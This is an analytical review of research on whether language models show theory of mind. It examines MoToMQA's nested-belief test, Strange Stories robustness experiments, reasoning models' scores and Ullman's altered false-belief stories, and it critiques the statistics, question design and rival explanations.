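| Order 4 | 41 (73%) | 44 (79%) | 46 (82%) |
| Order 5 | 46 (82%) | 43 (77%) | 55 (98%) |
| Order 6 | 52 (93%) | 40 (71%) | 46 (82%) |
| All mental-state statements (280 trials) | 248 (89%) | 236 (84%) | 253 (90%) |
| All factual statements (280 trials) | 264 (94%) | 262 (94%) | 273 (98%) |

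Across all orders, GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly from the adults' scores, while Flan-PaLM's were significantly lower. The adults and both models did better on facts than on mental states. Forgetting the story doesn't seem to explain why people scored lower on mental states, since they scored 92% on those questions when they could still see the story and 89% when they could not. The models always had the story in the prompt, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4's 89% with the 92%.

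The researchers queried the Google models in February 2023, GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024. The scores were therefore about two to three years old when the journal version came out in January 2026.

The other three models did much worse. On the mental-state statements, Google's PaLM got 59% right, GPT-3.5 got 53%, and Google's LaMDA got 50% by answering "true" to everything. The answers of PaLM and GPT-3.5 also depended on the wording of the question. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when that word came first and 47% when it came second.

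PaLM got 60% of the factual statements right and GPT-3.5 got 63%, when guessing would give 50%. These figures don't support Street and colleagues' claim that the two models did well on factual statements but poorly on mental states. Because both models scored this low on plain facts, we can't learn much from their results about the difficulty of nested beliefs.

PaLM and Flan-PaLM are still useful to compare because they differ only in instruction tuning. Tuning seems to have raised the score on mental states from 59% to 84%, but the score on facts rose even more, from 60% to 94%. The researchers suggest that very large models have a potential for theory of mind that tuning is needed to bring out. The larger gain on facts makes it seem more likely that tuning mainly taught the model to answer questions of this kind, as the rival explanation of van Duijn and colleagues' results would predict.

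### Did GPT-4 beat people at the sixth order?

GPT-4 got 52 of the 56 sixth-order trials right and the adults got 46. The researchers compared the scores with McNemar's test, which counts only the trials that one side got right and the other got wrong. They report no significant difference at this order, but they write in both the abstract and the conclusion that GPT-4 did better than people.

The paper does not give the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good, but we can narrow it down from the error counts. GPT-4 made 4 errors and the adults made 10. If they shared none, the split is 10 trials to 4 in GPT-4's favour, and p is about 0.18. If they shared three, the split is 7 to 1 and p is about 0.07. Four shared errors would give a split of 6 to 0 and a p of 0.03, which would have been significant. The result favours GPT-4, but chance could plausibly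 have produced it.

At the fifth order, the adults got 55 right and GPT-4 got 46, a significant difference (p = 0.012). That p-value matches a split in which only the adults were right on 10 trials and only GPT-4 was right on 1. The study therefore has better evidence that people beat GPT-4 at the fifth order than that GPT-4 beat people at the sixth.

Even the fifth-order result is weaker than it looks. The 56 trials are 14 statements, each repeated four times with small changes, so they are not independent. If GPT-4 misunderstands a statement, it will probably do so under all four conditions, and one mistake will count as four errors. Its ten errors at the fifth order could come from as few as three statements, and its four errors at the sixth order from just one.

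*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for tests with groups of related questions. If the answers within a group always agree, the correction treats the group as one observation, which would leave 14 observations per order here instead of 56. Statements about the same story may also be related, and there are only seven stories. *Position* (2025) finds that this correction is unreliable for small tests, and advises against standard error formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

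With so few statements, a lead of two or three means little. Surveying 29,000 people makes the majority answer to each statement quite reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of statements. The data are public, so other researchers can check how many statements caused the errors.

### Why was the fifth order easier than the fourth?

The adults' score rose significantly, from 82% at the fourth order to 98% at the fifth, then fell back to 82% at the sixth. The rise is a problem for the test, because its statements are supposed to get harder with each order. A reader who can follow what Jonas knows about what Omar wants Leila to think should also be able to follow what Omar wants Leila to think, since the longer chain contains the shorter one.

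Street and colleagues suggest that people may start to use a different mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4, whose score also rose after the fourth order, may have learned this pattern from human writing. This seems unlikely. If people had a process that worked so well for five orders, they would probably use it for four too. The study also has no separate evidence that such a process exists.

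A simpler explanation is that some of the fourth-order statements were unusually confusing. The adults' ten errors at this order could come from just three statements. One might be the fourth-order statement that the researchers left unchanged after people did badly on it in the pilot study. GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM also did much worse at the fourth order than at the third, as we would expect if some of the statements were confusing.

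In the 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues argued against this explanation because Flan-PaLM's score did not rise again at the fifth order. But the score fell by only one trial, from 44 to 43, and different statements can confuse different models. In the 2026 version, the researchers concede that the structure of the fourth-order statements might make them especially hard, though they found nothing abnormal about the statements.

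A later audit, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the orders themselves. Its example is a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knew that the others were watching, a reader only has to remember where it went. If each missed a different move, the reader needs a separate event in the story to work out each belief. The question's effective order is the number of separate events needed.

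The audit covered all 70 of MoToMQA's statements about mental states. It did not count the reader's mental state, so a sixth-order statement should contain five nested mental states.

| Published order | Nested states expected | Nested states found | Average effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 3–4 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 3–4 | 2.00 |

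The fifth-order and sixth-order statements have fewer levels of nesting than their published orders indicate, because those orders count every mental-state verb, including verbs in clauses that are joined side by side rather than nested. O'Grady and colleagues had found the same fault in some of the older questions. By this audit, none of MoToMQA's "sixth-order" statements is sixth-order, so GPT-4's score of 93% and the adults' score of 82% can't show that either follows nested beliefs at that depth.

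The average effective order is the same for the fourth and fifth orders, which removes one reason to expect people to do worse at the fifth but doesn't explain why they did so much better. These averages are approximate because a language model judged which events supported each belief.

You and colleagues also wrote new questions in which every added belief depends on a different event. They tested four leading models of 2026 on these questions, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% with one belief to 20% with four. When they could reason first, their accuracy with four beliefs rose to about 60%.

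People found the new questions hard too. In a small pilot with three stories, which they could not reread, they got about 7% right on questions with four beliefs, compared with 42% on questions that allowed shortcuts. People had to answer in their own words, so guessing helped much less than on MoToMQA. But the gap suggests that shortcuts can account for a large part of a high score on deeply nested questions.

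### More than surface statistics?

Street and colleagues argue that GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM have some abilities that go beyond "manipulation of superficial statistical relationships". They give three reasons:

- The stories and statements were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.
- Text used for training probably contains few examples of higher-order reasoning about minds.
- Changes to the prompt made no significant difference to the two models' scores.

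The first reason is good evidence against memorisation, but a model can find a shortcut in a story it has never seen. According to the audit, 21 true statements have at least three nested mental states, and for 10 of them the story states the nested mental state outright. A model can get those 10 right by matching each statement to a sentence in the story.

The second reason is harder to assess. People may rarely say sentences with five nested thoughts, but novels and gossip often describe one person misjudging what another knows. A model could learn a lot from these descriptions without seeing the nesting spelled out.

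Third, the prompt changes were small. The researchers removed some instructions, added labels for the question and the answer, and swapped the order of "true" and "false", but left the stories and statements as they were. These changes are enough to show that GPT-4 was more robust than PaLM, whose answers changed with the order of those two words. A harder check would change a detail of the story so that the correct answer changes too.

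Street and colleagues became more cautious between the preprint and the 2026 version. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM" (theory of mind). In the 2026 abstract, they instead suggest that the language abilities of large models may support more complex inferences about minds. Neither version reaches a firm conclusion about whether the models have theory of mind in the human sense. In the later one, they add that a model can succeed at a task without having the underlying ability, and that researchers can be more confident if it also does well on different tasks that need the same ability.

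They list several other limits. The test is small, is entirely in English, and covers only one aspect of theory of mind. It does not separate thoughts from feelings, although models might handle one better than the other. The researchers did not study how the models arrived at their answers. All the stories are about other people, and the task is only to judge a statement as true or false, so a model that does well may still fail to track what the person it is talking to knows and wants.

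## Strange Stories with clues removed or distractions added

A model that understands a story should still explain it correctly when the story has fewer clues or includes a few irrelevant facts. Street and colleagues varied only their prompts, and van Duijn and colleagues reworded their stories without trying to make them harder. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026) removed clues from the stories or added distractions, and tested five language models and 30 university students.

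GPT-4o did about as well as the students. When the researchers removed clues, three much smaller models lost far more points than the students did. However, the hardest stories were about invented animals and required no reasoning about people's minds.

### The 34 stories

Most of the stories come from White and colleagues' 2009 revision of the test. Babarczy and colleagues added the six about invented animals. Each original story has about 80 to 120 words and one open "why" or "how" question.

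| Set | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | 8 | Why does the captured soldier say that his army's tanks are in the mountains? |
| Physical | 12 | A burglar steps over an alarm beam, then treads on something small and furry, which runs away. Why does the alarm go off? |
| Animal | 8 | The leader of a group often attacks weaker animals. Why does a very small chicken have few feathers left? |
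| Invented animal | 6 | Floots climb so high that they get drowsy. How can scavengers that climb badly eat them without hunting? |

The researchers removed clues in stages, first cutting repetitions of the key facts, then both explicit mentions of mental states and words that signal cause and effect.

The captured-soldier story has many such clues. It makes the same point three times: the prisoner will not want to tell his captors where the tanks are, he will want to save his army, and he will not let them find the tanks. The words "They know that" reveal the captors' thoughts, and "and so" links the prisoner's loyalty to the lie the captors expect. Without "They know that", readers have to infer that the captors expect a lie, which is the first step in understanding the double bluff.

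For the versions with distractions, the researchers kept all the clues and added two facts, one about the main character, animal or object and one about something else prominent in the story. In the captured-soldier story, they added that the prisoner has a serious concussion from the fighting and that his army's tanks can move to a new place very quickly.

The researchers also wrote milder versions of both changes, but they reported results only for the original stories and the most heavily changed versions.

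### Five models and thirty students

The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, Phi 3 from Microsoft (14 billion parameters), Gemma 2 from Google (9 billion) and LLaMA 3.1 from Meta (8 billion). The researchers ran the last three on a personal computer with 16 GB of memory. That is too little for the full versions, so they probably used compressed ones, which may do slightly worse.

Each model was prompted to include its reasoning and answered every version of every story five times at a temperature of 0.5. The analysis counted each model's five runs as five participants, although, like Strachan and colleagues' repeated sessions, they all came from the same model.

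The students were native Hungarian speakers with advanced certificates in English. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of about ten. One group read the original stories, another read the versions with fewer clues, and the third read the versions with distractions. The students saw each story with its question but typed their answer on a new screen that showed only the question, so they had to remember the story. The models had the whole story in the prompt when they answered.

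One person marked all of the roughly 3,600 answers on the usual scale of two, one or no points, and the paper reports no check by a second rater. Raters usually agree on this test, so the marks are probably not far off. But a rater can often recognise a chatbot's answer by its style, and a second rater who did not know the purpose of the study would have provided some protection against bias.

### Removing clues

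Across all versions, GPT-4o's average score did not differ significantly from the students' (p = .186). The other four models scored significantly lower.

Babarczy and colleagues then estimated how much each change affected the odds of a higher mark. They report the effects as logarithms, but the table shows them as multipliers, where 1 means no effect.

| | Clues removed | Distractions added |
|---|---|---|
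| Students | 0.78 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 (not significant) | 0.66 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Phi 3 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Suppose a test-taker has a 90% chance of full marks on an original story, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.78 lowers the chance to about 88%, while multiplying them by 0.12 lowers it to about 52%.

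The study's firmest result is that removing clues lowered the scores of Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3 significantly more than it lowered the students' scores. The students' scores hardly changed, which suggests that the shortened stories still contained enough information for a good answer. The paper's conclusion says GPT-3.5's score also fell more than people's, but the difference was not significant (p = .136).

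Gemma 2's results show why the changes were worth making. Removing clues lowered its performance more than any other model's. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment by Bujka, Lukács and colleagues, compared scores on the original stories alone and found no significant difference between Gemma 2 and the students. Anyone who had used only the standard test might have concluded that this small model explained stories as well as people do.

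Babarczy and colleagues interpret the smaller models' losses as a sign of "a superficial form of ToM", meaning that the models rely on cues in the wording. But only 8 of the 34 stories are about mental states, and the researchers combined all 34 when they estimated the effects of the changes. Gemma 2 may have lost many of its points on stories about other things, such as burglar alarms and chickens. The results are good evidence that the small models need more help from a text than people do, but they can't show whether this is especially true of reasoning about minds.

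Kozachenko, Guiomar and Stanczak (2025), in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, analysed six models' answers to theory-of-mind questions about 2,860 stories. The models got 74–95% right on linguistically complex stories that described mental states explicitly, but only 51–77% on simpler stories that left them implicit. Verbs of knowing were associated with 4–10% higher accuracy. Because the two groups contained different stories, something other than the wording may explain part of the gap. Babarczy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same stories.

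Ackerman (2026) instead gave models more help in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. In his text-based game, a player decides whether to tell a teammate what is in a container. The player loses half a point for telling, so telling is worthwhile only if the teammate has a false belief. Models that couldn't write out their reasoning chose correctly 64% of the time. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, they chose correctly 97% of the time. They evidently understood the rules and could use information about beliefs, but often failed to work out that information from the events.

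Memorisation could also explain GPT-4o's resilience. White and colleagues published the stories with a marking guide, so both may well be in the model's training data. The captured-soldier story is still easy to recognise after a few cuts, and a model that had learned the standard explanation could repeat it without the missing clues. Van Duijn and colleagues found that rewording hardly affected large tuned models, which makes memorisation less likely, but they did not test GPT-4o. Removing clues from newly written stories would be a better check.

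### Adding distractions

The extra facts significantly lowered the scores of the students and of every model except GPT-4o. But when the researchers compared the drops directly, GPT-4o's was not significantly smaller than the students' (p = .632), so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o is harder to distract than people are. No other model's drop differed significantly from the students' either.

The drop in the students' marks with distractions is uncertain. Bujka and colleagues used a simpler statistical model, which treated all the students as a single test-taker, and found no significant effect of distractions on the students or on any of the models. The 2026 analysis is more suitable because it allows for differences between students and treats the marks as ordered categories. But with only about ten students in each group, a few weaker readers in one group could noticeably affect the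 result.

The students also had to keep a longer story in mind while typing an answer in a second language. A native speaker who could reread the text might have found the extra facts easier to ignore.

Some of the extra facts may be relevant. A man with a serious concussion might reveal the location of the tanks because he is confused. If the tanks can move quickly, he might also think that telling the truth will do little harm. Both are sensible explanations of why he says "in the mountains", but the marking guide gives full marks only for the double bluff. The double bluff is still the best answer, because the story describes him as very clever and determined to protect the tanks. But a student who mentions the concussion has not necessarily lost track of the story. If other stories had similar additions, some of the students' lost points may reflect reasonable alternative readings.

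Ackerman added events that did not change what the players had to keep track of. These events had only small, inconsistent effects on models that answered without written reasoning, but extra changes in what the characters knew or believed lowered these models' accuracy. Story length therefore seems to be less of a problem for them than repeated changes in belief.

### Did GPT-4o match people?

Babarczy and colleagues describe GPT-4o as performing "comparably to humans". This fairly describes its average scores, but the evidence that it is as robust as people is weaker, because a non-significant result may mean either that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one.

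The standard errors are large, so the effects on GPT-4o are uncertain. Its multiplier for removed clues was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 1.16, so the true effect could be a large drop or no drop. For distractions, the interval runs from about 0.30 to 1.45, which includes the students' estimate of 0.33. GPT-4o's estimated loss from missing clues was larger than the students', but neither loss was significant.

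To show that GPT-4o and people are equally robust, the researchers would have had to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter, then test enough people and stories to rule out a larger one. They had eight mental-state stories and about ten students per condition, too few to do this with much precision.

The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and de Haan and colleagues had already reported near-perfect scores on seven types of Strange Stories for newer models. The weaknesses of Gemma 2 and Phi 3 therefore provide little evidence about the best models of 2026. Those models may be at least as robust as GPT-4o, but Gemma 2's results show that high scores on the standard stories are not enough to establish this.

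### What the invented animals add

Babarczy and colleagues wrote the invented-animal stories to test how well people and models reason when they can't rely on what they already know. Many readers will have heard of pecking orders among chickens, but they can't know anything about floots, which are made up. In the story, no animal can stay conscious above a certain height, and only floots can climb that high. Readers have to work out that some floots presumably pass out and fall to where the scavengers can reach them.

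The students averaged 1.52 out of 2 on these stories, and GPT-4o averaged 1.43. Both averaged at least 1.84 on each of the other three sets, including the stories about mental states. The other four models' scores fell steadily from the animal stories through the physical and mental-state stories to the invented-animal stories.

The lowest scores came from stories that required only putting several unfamiliar facts together. The mental-state stories were easy for GPT-4o and the students. Much of the difficulty in the experiment may therefore lie in general inference rather than in reasoning about minds.

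White and colleagues had matched most of their story sets for difficulty, but the invented-animal stories were new and may just have been harder. They were also the only stories that models could not have seen in training, though this can't explain why the students did worst on them too.

The other control stories may also involve some mind-reading, as White and colleagues' results suggest. Their nature stories would have been a cleaner comparison, but Babarczy and colleagues left them out.

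*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides more direct evidence for general inference by examining the internals of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model about the size of Phi 3. The study compares how the model handles false beliefs, outdated photographs, and copies of data in computer code that kept their old values. In all three cases, the model has to distinguish an old record from the current state of things.

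The researchers replaced the output of individual attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words), one at a time, and measured how the model's answer changed. Largely the same heads mattered in the belief, photograph and code tasks. Across heads, the effects in the belief task correlated at .76 with those in the photograph task and at .90 with those in the code task. Adding a signal taken from the photograph task shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than adding the signal from the belief task itself.

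This model therefore seems to solve false-belief tasks largely with a general method for detecting outdated records, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has some processing specific to beliefs. That method probably can't account for success on the Strange Stories, because explaining why a girl pretends to like a pile of books requires more than detecting an outdated record.

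## Reasoning models on both tests

The four main experiments so far included no reasoning models. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported results for several reasoning models on the materials the Leiden group had used in 2023. The models scored close to the maximum on both the Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory task. They did much worse on two kinds of altered false-belief story, but people had failed the same two kinds in an earlier experiment.

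### Scores close to the maximum

De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off, so they tested it with and without reasoning. The paper does not give Claude's version number. The same scores appear in de Haan's bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (2025), dated 27 August 2025, so all the models are from that summer or earlier.

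Only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the Sally-Anne tasks. It got one of the three second-order stories wrong because it mixed up what the two characters knew. The next table shows the Strange Stories scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | First five types | Sarcasm | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, with thinking | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude, without thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
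| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3-mini | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The first five types are lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. Each type had three two-point stories, so a score of 0.83 means one lost point and 0.67 means two. Altogether the models lost 6 of 210 points, all on two stories. Claude lost two points both with and without thinking, so reasoning made no difference to its total.

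On the Imposing Memory Task, Claude averaged 100% with thinking and 92% without. The table leaves out the levels at which every model got everything right.

| Model | Nested beliefs, level 3 | Facts, level 1 | Facts, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, with thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, without thinking | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
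| Grok-3-mini | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The models lost marks on nested beliefs only at level 3, which is fourth-order if the reader is counted. They answered deeper questions correctly, so they had not reached a limit on nesting. De Haan and colleagues point out that the errors fell on the same questions, which may simply have been hard.

The paper reports slightly more than twice as many errors about beliefs as about facts, but the models lost about six points on each. The difference seems to come from giving every level equal weight, regardless of how many questions it had. GPT-5 scored 0.75 on the level 3 belief questions because of one half-marked answer, so there must have been only two of them. Levels 1 and 4 seem to have had four factual questions each.

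Some mistakes came from answering a different question from the one asked. One statement was that Hannah had thought Ama knew that Abi had gone home sick. A model answered that Ama did not know, which doesn't address what Hannah thought. Claude's reasoning summaries suggest how thinking helps avoid this mistake. When asked whether Ama thought that Matthias believed Hannah liked him, Claude noted that Matthias is the one with a crush on Hannah, and that readers learn of Ama's suspicion only through Hannah.

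### The spilled flour and the shed

Claude (with thinking) and Grok-3-mini each lost a point on the sarcasm story, in which a father asks his son Kim to clean the kitchen. Kim decides to clean inside the cabinets too, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had seen only the clean part of the kitchen.

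That is possible, but he would have to overlook the flour everywhere. Sarcasm is clearly the better answer, and one point out of two seems fair. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models went wrong because they can't picture the kitchen. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude without thinking got full marks from the same text.

Claude lost this point only when thinking. In Ackerman's game about what teammates know, extra descriptive text made thinking models less accurate, apparently because it gave them chances to "talk themselves into confusion". One lost point is too little evidence to conclude that this happened to Claude, but a model that lists many explanations has more chances to choose a poor one.

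The shed answer, from the hide-and-seek story, is easier to defend. In the story, a very smart player chooses the better but more obvious hiding place. DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude considered a double bluff but concluded that the player, who is trying not to be found immediately, simply wanted the better cover.

Good cover is a sensible reason to hide in a shed, so a player in the hide-and-seek story could make the same choice with or without a double bluff. The captured soldier has no such reason to tell the truth, since without the double bluff he would be betraying his army. In the hide-and-seek story, the double bluff is still the fuller answer, because it explains why a smart player was not put off by how obvious the shed was. But choosing good cover as the explanation doesn't show that a model failed to understand the player's thinking.

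A rater who accepted it would restore four of the six lost points. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so they can't show how many adults would give the expected answer.

### Ullman's altered false-belief stories

A model may do well on a false-belief story by matching it to a familiar type and giving the usual answer. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested for this by changing details so that the usual answer became wrong.

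He started from two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed in Michal Kosinski's research. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the usual answer (chocolate or the basket) after each change, when completing a sentence about what the character believes.

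| Change | Probability of the usual answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
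| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

(In the story with transparent containers, a glass chest replaces the basket.)

The failures were not completely uniform. When the sentence about the transparent bag was about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 gave popcorn a probability of 58%, but an accidental double space in the prompt switched the answer to chocolate.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a good average score. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply. The comparison works only if the altered stories have clear answers, which Ullman assumed but did not check by testing people.

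### People fail some of them too

Strachan and colleagues did test people. They made the last four changes in the table to three stories, about a cat, a carton of orange juice and some biscuits. Of the 757 participants, 152 read an unaltered story and 605 read an altered one, with about 50 people reading each version.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was on top of them, and when the character had heard about the move. People also failed the first two, usually answering that the character would look in the old place even though the object was in plain view. People did better when the character had heard about the move and when the question was about the person who had moved the object.

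The wording may explain much of this. The story ends with John entering the room, not knowing what happened while he was away, and the question is where he will look for the cat when he comes back. Readers may take the question to mean where he will go first. The words "look for" also suggest that he hasn't seen the cat yet.

Strachan and colleagues also note that in the two changes that people failed, the character can learn the truth only after returning, while in the other two the character knows it beforehand. They caution that people and models may have failed for different reasons. Either may have followed a familiar script or overlooked that the object was visible.

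### The transparent container with the wrong label

The transparent bag story is different because Sam reads the bag's label and so must be looking at the bag. Strachan and colleagues did not give people this story. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step GPT-4 was missing. They changed the wording of 14 such stories a little at a time and ran each version 20 times.

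| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what it says | 27% |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 chose between two answers, so 20% is far below the 50% expected by chance, and it was consistently following the label. Explaining what "transparent" means did not help, but saying that the character recognised the contents helped a great deal. This suggests that GPT-4 was not inferring that the character knew what the contents were from the fact that the character had looked at them.

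Pi and colleagues describe this as a failure of common-sense inference. It is also partly a failure of theory of mind, because working out what people know from what they can see is a basic part of that ability. The experiment shows more precisely where GPT-4 went wrong, but the sentence that raised the score to 90% also comes close to stating what the character believes.

### The 2026 versions

De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories because Ullman's had been public for over two years when they ran their experiment. In some, Jake finds a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that is full of toys, or a road sign that he can't read. In others, Adu leaves a flower somewhere and Lin moves it. Each story had two questions, and the table shows the average score.

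| Change | Claude, with thinking | Claude, without | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box, wrong label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Jake cannot read the sign | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A trusted friend told him | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| He wrote the label himself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Flower in transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
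| Flower on the containers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin told Adu about the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper also prints a story that asks about Lin, who moved the flower, but gives no scores for it.

The models did far better than GPT-3.5 on most of the changes. They lost some of the remaining marks because the questions were awkward. In the road-sign story, the models had to say which way Jake would turn, although he had no information, and GPT-5 got no marks for its answer. DeepSeek R1 went back and forth over whether "he is delighted to find it" was part of the story or a statement to judge, understandably, since the prompt runs the two together.

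Nearly every model failed the same two kinds of story that people had failed. De Haan and colleagues think that these stories require a reader to picture the scene, and that models can't do this. They do not discuss the control with people, who can picture a room but still gave the same answer as the models. The new story about the flower on the containers also leaves out Ullman's sentence about looking around the room, so a reader may reasonably think that Adu has only just walked in. These scores of zero are therefore weak evidence that the models lack theory of mind.

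They may still show reliance on a script. In its reasoning about the flower, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and went straight from what Adu last knew to where he would look, without considering whether he could now see the flower. It would be fairer to state that Adu has looked around the room and then ask where he thinks the flower is, after checking that people answer this version correctly.

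### Does reasoning make answers more reliable?

De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning training makes models more likely to reach answers that they could already find, without giving them a new ability. They take this idea from a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that a base model can solve the same problems as a reasoning model if it has enough attempts. If a model has probability p of being right on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

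1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, is 0.2, a model usually fails but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Training that raised p to 0.9 would greatly improve the model's score without enabling it to solve any problem it could never solve before. On this view, Ullman's changes showed that models were easily thrown off, not that they lacked theory of mind.

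Claude's results are the best evidence for this view. Excluding the two kinds of story that people also fail, its score on the altered stories was 1.00 with thinking and 0.70 without. In the story where Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it himself, Claude without thinking answered that he would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake would remember what he had put in the box.

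This exchange also shows a problem with the comparison. Claude's second answer began "You're right to question this!", so it may have taken the question as a hint that it was wrong. The researchers gave one point for such corrections. They did not ask models that displayed their reasoning to explain their answers on these stories, so those models had no chance to correct them. The 0.70 may therefore be too high.

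A more serious problem is that Claude without thinking is not a base model. It has had the same training as Claude with thinking, but doesn't write out its reasoning. The comparison can show that writing out steps helps Claude on some stories, but not what the training added. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing DeepSeek R1 with its base model over many attempts. Raters would have to mark the explanations as well, because a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will soon get it right at least once if it has many attempts.

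The paper also reprints benchmark results from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues. In one benchmark of reworded stories like the Sally-Anne task, the character is sometimes mistaken and sometimes right.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% |
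| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o is the only model in this table that is not a reasoning model. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, and its average stayed at 64%. It seems to have become more biased towards treating characters as mistaken, rather than more reliable. In contrast, o1's score on true beliefs rose with more effort. There is better support for the idea that reasoning makes models more reliable in a benchmark that requires a model to answer every question about a story correctly. DeepSeek R1 scored 38% on it and GPT-4o scored 11%, but o3-mini never scored above 2%.

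Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found no consistent advantage for reasoning models either. They compared nine models on three benchmarks. On ToMBench, the reasoning models did better than related models without reasoning. They did worse on ToMATO, a set of conversations, and sometimes better and sometimes worse on HiToM, a test of nested beliefs. On HiToM, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest.

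Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on complex questions about minds. However, they limited answers to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated at about that length, so the limit may have caused some of them by cutting answers off. HiToM is also a doubtful measure of deep nesting, since You and colleagues found that only 3 of its 120 fourth-order questions depend on four separate events.

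Reasoning therefore seems to help on some tests but not others. The reliability account is plausible for Claude on the altered stories, but de Haan and colleagues report too few results to support it as a general rule.

### Models released since then

GPT-5 appears to be the newest model with published scores on either test, but current models are more than a year newer. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving code written by language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October. These newer models would probably score close to the maximum too, since the 2025 models were already near it.

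In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a related test, Strachan and colleagues' false-belief stories. The models averaged 77% on false beliefs, compared with 98% for people. Only three of the models used built-in reasoning, and many were small, so the result is weak evidence of how the leading reasoning models would perform.

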